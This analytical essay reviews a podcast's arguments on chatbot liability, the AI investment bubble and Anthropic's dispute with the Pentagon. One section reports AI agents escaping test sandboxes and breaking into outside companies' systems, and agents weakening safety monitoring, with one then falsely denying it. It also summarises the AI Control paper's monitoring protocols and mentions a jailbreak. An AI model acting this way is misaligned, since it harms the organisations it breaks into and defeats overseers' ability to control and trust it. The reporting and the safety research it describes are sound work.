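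Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Their attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

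The states' allegation about how OpenAI presented ChatGPT is closer to Haimes's complaint about marketing than to Krawczuk's theory of alignment. Haimes thinks companies sell chatbots as "everything machines". An advertisement for Meta's Llama showed it writing a marathon plan. His girlfriend, a runner, then asked Llama for one and thought that following the plan could injure someone. He also objected that Anthropic's usage policy treated therapy as healthcare but exempted "wellness", although a conversation about stress can easily become one about depression. He overstated the restriction when he said that the policy ruled out therapy. Anthropic listed therapy as a high-risk use, which a business could offer if a qualified professional reviewed the advice and users knew that AI was involved. But he was right that the exemption leaves users to work out which kind of conversation they are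 having.

### Rules from self-driving cars

The hosts propose regulating chatbots more like self-driving cars. A car company sets out an operational design domain, the conditions in which its system should work and has been tested, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. To test driverless cars in California, the company needs a permit and has to explain why it believes the cars are safe. Krawczuk said chatbot companies instead release a product to everyone and learn about the dangers afterwards.

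Krawczuk and Haimes want the maker of a chatbot to state what it is for, meet the rules that already cover that use, and accept liability when it does harm. A chatbot for mental health would have to meet the same standard as other mental health software. A trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth College suggests how this could work. They gave Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness, to about half of 210 adults for four weeks, while the rest waited. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, much more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary. Therabot talks like a person, so a person-like chatbot can help people when its makers limit its purpose and monitor its use.

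Most chatbots have no such supervision. Krawczuk cited Ben Recht's essay *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*, which criticises companies for guarding against bioweapons more carefully than against suicide. Haimes pointed out that Anthropic had recently added a safeguard for conversations about suicide. Krawczuk wanted the chatbot to show a big red warning with a helpline and end the conversation. Haimes said the wording of such a message matters a great deal, and that the system should ideally help the person reach care.

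The hosts also described liability slightly differently. Krawczuk referred to the purpose a company states for its product, and Haimes to the purpose people actually use it for. Under Krawczuk's version, a company could write "not for therapy" in its terms and escape responsibility while millions of people confided in its chatbot. Haimes's version prevents this, but a court would have to decide how much of a death to blame on the chatbot. Courts already make such judgments. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the blame for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to a distracted driver who had been using its Autopilot.

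The hosts disagreed about whether Tesla's case shows that the car rules work. Tesla sells "Full Self-Driving" as driver assistance, with a human responsible, and so avoids most of the rules for testing driverless cars. Krawczuk took this as a sign that the rules have force, since Tesla stays out of the testing scheme to avoid reporting its failures. Haimes replied that rules don't work against bad faith if a company can put cars with a feature by that name on public roads. Both had a point, since California could enforce its rules but took more than three years to do so. Its motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022, and a judge agreed in December 2025.

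Krawczuk's claim about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was weaker. He said Waymo hadn't killed anybody because it follows the process, and he declared "checkmate" when he found no website called waymodeaths.com. Haimes thought there might have been one or two deaths. People had died in crashes involving Waymo cars, though the cars do not appear to have caused them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second car struck them.

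Even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The US averages about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate there would still be about a one in five chance of no deaths over that distance. Injuries are more common, so they provide better evidence. Waymo's researchers found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. That doesn't show whether the permit process made the cars safer. Cruise, a rival, also had California permits when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023. The state then suspended those permits, an option regulators don't have with chatbots that need no permit.

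### Agents outside their sandboxes

In 2026 the hosts turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The muckrAIkers description of "Sandboxes Are Optional Now, Apparently" refers to a wave of agents slipping their "(very loose) leashes" in late July. A sandbox is a closed computer environment for running tests. CSIS's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* discussed reports that OpenAI's models had escaped one during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* then reported that Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations' systems during internal tests, and that this had gone unnoticed for months.

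Much of this supports the hosts. A test environment that a model can leave is an engineering failure, and so is a break-in that nobody notices for months. The hosts' liability proposal depends on people finding out that something went wrong. According to CSIS, METR spent six days investigating the Hugging Face incident, but a speaker on Lawfare pointed out that AI companies then had no duty to disclose such events. The same speaker thought agents might also have compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, which METR's report did not cover.

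Other details fit the alignment view better. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) discussed an agent that recognised in its written reasoning that it was outside the scope of its task. The hosts distrust such reasoning traces, but OpenAI reported something similar in October without relying on one. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

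Underspecification explains some of this without appealing to values. An agent may break into a system to reach its goal if its designers haven't ruled that out. But if an agent can recognise a limit and cross it anyway, stating the limit more clearly won't be enough. Alignment researchers had warned for years about capable systems that pursue a goal in ways their designers never wanted, and the hosts' remedies for chatbots do little to prevent this.

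*AI Control*, a paper listed in the hosts' August 2025 notes, addresses both problems. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage its users, and tested ways of catching it. They had a weaker, more trusted model review its code and people check the most suspicious pieces. These methods didn't require making the model resemble a person or deciding what its values were. The researchers work in AI safety, so their paper is hard to reconcile with Krawczuk's claim that the field's approach causes the harm.

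## How do the hosts read companies, money and governments?

Haimes and Krawczuk propose holding chatbot makers liable for harm, which would be expensive for an industry whose finances they already doubted. In October 2024, OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and expected to lose about $5 billion that year. The hosts asked why anyone would fund such a company.

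The hosts considered five outcomes for OpenAI in *Winter is Coming for OpenAI*, according to its chapter titles. OpenAI's models could become a commodity, with rivals selling equally good ones and pushing the price down towards cost, or OpenAI could build AGI. The other three are titled "best plausible case", "many ways to bust" and "shock factor". The hosts spent more than eleven minutes on the commodity outcome and forty seconds on AGI, even though AGI would best have justified the investors' money.

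In 2025, muckrAIkers' *Breaking Down the Economics of AI* sorted claims about AI's economic effects into three groups: that companies would automate expensive work such as programming, that they would get rid of "cost centers" such as call centres and corporate art, and that the whole economy would grow explosively. The hosts thought most of the productivity claims failed in practice. One of their examples was Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted of replacing customer service staff with AI and then started hiring people again.

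Their notes also link to a University of Chicago working paper on Danish workers, which found that chatbots had changed earnings and working hours by no more than about 1%. This was good evidence against the claim that a boom had already begun, but weaker evidence about the future, because the data predated the coding tools that changed Krawczuk's mind.

### The case for popping the bubble

By the December 2025 episode *Tech Bros Love AI Waifus*, the hosts were calling AI an economic bubble and hoping it would burst. They read OpenAI's plans for erotica, advertising and shopping as signs that a company that had promised cancer cures now needed to show investors that its users were hooked.

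Krawczuk drew on the work of Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes. When nobody knows what something is worth and there are plausible stories on both sides, its price can move a long way to fit whichever story is convenient. Krawczuk thought AI companies had reached that point, since only extremely high valuations could justify their spending. He also compared the boom to an earlier one in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by hand. After some easy early successes, progress became harder and funding dried up, although people still use the technology. He placed that boom in the 1970s, and although most of the money came in the 1980s, the comparison still works.

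He was less careful in another argument, where he cited a Harvard economist's estimate that, without data centres, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. Haimes had just argued that AI was taking investment away from other industries. If so, some of that money would have gone elsewhere without AI, and growth would have been higher than 0.1%.

Krawczuk wanted to pop the AI bubble as soon as possible, a view he shared with Cory Doctorow. He said a crash would hurt in any case, but waiting risked a repeat of 2008. He suggested cutting off the companies' money and computing power, and the hosts recommended protesting against data centres, calling elected representatives and mocking AGI. Krawczuk also advised listeners who wanted the bubble to end not to buy OpenAI shares when the company went public, though he admitted they might make a lot of money if they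 did. Neither host estimated how much damage an early crash would do, so their case for causing one was incomplete.

As evidence that protest works, Haimes cited a Data Center Watch figure that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data-centre projects. The episode description shortened this to "blocked", although most of the total was for delayed projects. Haimes and Krawczuk later added a note saying that the source was "actually a pro-data-center campaign" and that the numbers "still seem ok". They deserve credit for the disclosure, but they didn't explain why the numbers seemed ok, and a campaign that wants developers to take protesters seriously has a motive to overstate the total.

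Two weeks later, Krawczuk softened his forecast. He still expected a crash, but he thought all the main companies might survive it if they went public early or raised enough cash. They would have to stop being a "massive growth and research grift" and start making specialised tools for building software. He called this a small update, from thinking the companies were doomed to thinking they had a chance. Haimes remained more sceptical. muckrAIkers' *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic* links to a report that Anthropic was already preparing for a possible flotation in 2026.

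### The bubble in 2026

The crash had not come by July 2026, when the hosts spent five minutes of *The Finding-Out Era of AI* on the "Anatomy of an AI Bubble". They had just discussed SpaceX's flotation, which they found suspiciously well timed, and their notes link to a SpaceX filing on its computing agreements with Anthropic and Google. Krawczuk had complained in December about "circular deals" between Nvidia and OpenAI. Such deals can make a boom look healthier than it is, because one AI company's spending becomes another's revenue. But companies in sound industries also buy from each other, so the deals alone don't prove there is a bubble.

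OpenAI's position is harder to judge. The loss that alarmed the hosts in 2024 came with expected revenue of only about $3.7 billion, so the company was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. In early July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic's Fable is back. But U.S. AI policy is still a mess* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the American government to take a 5% stake in it, and that it had reportedly made a breakthrough in using computing power efficiently. The breakthrough would lower its costs, but the offer of a stake could mean that OpenAI was worried about money, or only that it wanted political support in Washington.

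Some evidence supports the hosts' commodity outcome. In December 2025, Krawczuk said that the story of one company winning the whole market was fading. Google had caught up, with a yearly profit larger than everything OpenAI had ever raised and earned, and people were happy with a cheaper tool from the French company Mistral. But Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* described Anthropic's business with corporate customers as reaching "escape velocity" in 2026, which would be surprising if those customers considered the models interchangeable.

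Krawczuk had also said that people used to argue there was no bubble because the companies weren't borrowing to fund their spending. That argument was already weak when he spoke. The notes for *Tech Bros Love AI Waifus* link to the New York Times article *Debt Has Entered the A.I. Boom*, and Oracle, which provides data centres for OpenAI, was spending more than its business brought in. In 2026, the economist Dean Baker, who runs an "AI Bubble Monitor", was still warning The Real News that the productivity data didn't match the hype.

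The hosts never said when the crash would come, so they can't be shown to have missed it. Krawczuk's remark that a bubble that hasn't popped may still do so would be true in any year. Haimes came closer to a testable forecast when he said the bubble was "shaking". He pointed to investors betting against Nvidia, and Krawczuk pointed to a fall in share prices that had wiped out about $800 billion. But prices also fall sharply during booms that last for years. The call to pop the bubble was advice rather than a prediction. Krawczuk's revision was the most useful of these claims because it named checkable conditions. Even so, only a crash would show whether going public or raising cash is enough to save a company.

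### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In *The Enemy of My Enemy is Still a Corporation* (2026), recorded on 17 March, the hosts used a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to show how they work out a powerful organisation's motives. By their account, the dispute began after American forces used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

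On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying he could invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company cooperate or declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Amodei still refused. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued on 9 March. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract in the meantime. By 12 March, Science Friday's *How Is AI Being Used In The Iran War?* (2026) described Anthropic as "out" and OpenAI as "in".

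Haimes thought the designation was a punishment. The two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without. The military also gave itself six months to remove a supposed security risk. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, took a similar view. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the designation and found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case.

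The hosts sorted Anthropic's possible motives into three kinds:

- **Intrinsic values.** Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and may simply have meant what they said. Krawczuk summed up the two red lines as "don't do Terminator".
- **Rational self-interest.** Anthropic recruits people who want to work for the responsible AI company, and they might leave if it gave in. Refusing could also protect it from liability for illegal acts. Krawczuk's warning was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud.
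- **Realpolitik.** Haimes thought that anyone dealing with Trump has to hold a line somewhere, because he takes a mile when given an inch.

Both hosts were surprised that Anthropic didn't give in. Haimes had expected it to because it already let Palantir, a data company with large military contracts, use Claude in its products. Krawczuk said companies rarely resist like this unless somebody forces them to. The three motives help to organise an explanation afterwards, but they did not help the hosts predict what Anthropic would do. If Anthropic had given in, self-interest would have explained that too, because the company wanted the contracts, and so would realpolitik, because it had reason to fear Trump.

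Haimes also argued that Anthropic had drawn its line too late. He inferred that it was "highly likely" that the military had used Project Maven, a Palantir system that ran Claude, to select an Iranian girls' school as a bombing target. The New York Times had reported six days earlier that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target data, which treated the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. Officials doubted that new technology had caused the mistake. Maven may still have handled the target, but that reporting doesn't show that Claude chose it. Haimes went too far when he described the bombing as a result of Anthropic's earlier choices.

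### Could a company ever prove that it is sincere?

The hosts' main test is the credible commitment, an idea they took from the economist Thomas Schelling. They give more weight to statements and actions that carry a risk or sacrifice for whoever makes them. Haimes recalled that Anthropic had told the court it had lost $10 billion in deals. Its executives had actually warned that the designation could cost the company billions in 2026 revenue. His general point still holds, because a company risks more by lying to a court than by lying in a tweet.

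But a refusal is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would probably not refuse. Suppose that a sincere company would refuse nine times in ten and a selfish one three times in ten. A refusal then triples the odds that the company is sincere. If the selfish company would refuse seven times in ten, the odds rise by less than a third. Every selfish reason that the hosts found for Anthropic's refusal therefore weakens it as evidence of values. Krawczuk added that the dispute had brought Anthropic many customers, and that the company had probably hoped the Pentagon wouldn't carry out its threat. A refusal is weak evidence of a company's beliefs if the company doesn't expect to suffer for it.

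Haimes put some trust in a leaked memo that Amodei wrote to staff, because people are franker in private. But a memo to staff can also be meant to persuade, since by the hosts' own account Anthropic needs its employees to believe that it is one of the good guys. Haimes also remembered Amodei calling Trump or the government "mendacious", when Amodei had used the word about OpenAI's messaging.

Stratechery suggests a reading that doesn't quite fit the hosts' categories, in which Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. If so, the company could be both sincere and self-serving. The hosts' method could still show that Anthropic will keep a specific commitment despite a specific loss. For broader judgements, they look for a pattern, and they counted the Palantir partnership and the February decision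 to drop some safety commitments against Anthropic. Krawczuk agreed morally with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had warned people against treating Anthropic as an ally merely because it was fighting Trump.

### Was Fable a munition?

Anthropic clashed with the government again in June 2026, when the White House imposed export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all users. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, officials had learned from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and complained that Amodei didn't take it seriously enough. Fortune reported that the government lifted the controls about two weeks later, first for Mythos and then for Fable.

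In its notes for *The Finding-Out Era of AI*, muckrAIkers describes Fable as "classified as a munitions export". Fortune and thezvi call the measure export controls, a broader term that also covers civilian technology with military uses. American law treats munitions separately, so the show's phrase misstates Fable's legal status, though it works as a joke. A speaker on Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* also invoked munitions, proposing a T-shirt reading "this shirt is ammunition" as a joke about the 1990s, when the United States regulated encryption software as a munition.

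The same programme's account of the jailbreak makes the controls look hasty. Researchers had planted flaws in some code, asked Fable to fix them, and called the result a bypass of its safeguards. The hosts spent about twenty minutes trying to work out who the government was really punishing and why. A punishment was harder to infer here than in March, because officials had named a security problem, however weak.

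### From one bill to local action

The hosts' distrust of the Trump administration predates both disputes. In "One Big Bad Bill" (June 2025), they attacked the parts of Trump's budget bill that dealt with automated fraud detection, military AI and central databases of citizens, along with its ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Haimes admitted in *Double Podcast Drop on AI Safety* (2025) that he got "a little animated", and thought it justified. Eight days after "One Big Bad Bill" came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trump returned to the idea that December with an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws.

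Their warning about databases has held up better than most of their forecasts. The notes for the episode *Big Tech Plans to Move Fast and Break Democracy* (February 2026) link to a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that immigration officers were using a Palantir tool fed with Medicaid data. The hosts were right about the danger but wrong about its source, because agencies had arranged to share such data without relying on the bill.

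That episode is also their most openly political. The hosts accuse "techno-authoritarians" of helping to bring fascism to the United States, and spend several minutes on Palantir and its co-founder Peter Thiel. The notes for the closing chapter, on local action, link to Indivisible, which organises local political groups, and to organisations that research how technology could serve the public better.

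Haimes and Krawczuk question some arguments that might help a local campaign. Haimes called the complaint about data centres' water use "more shaky" than the one about electricity. muckrAIkers' *All Episodes* lists a later episode with seven questions for judging claims about water. The hosts consider most of these claims "garbage".
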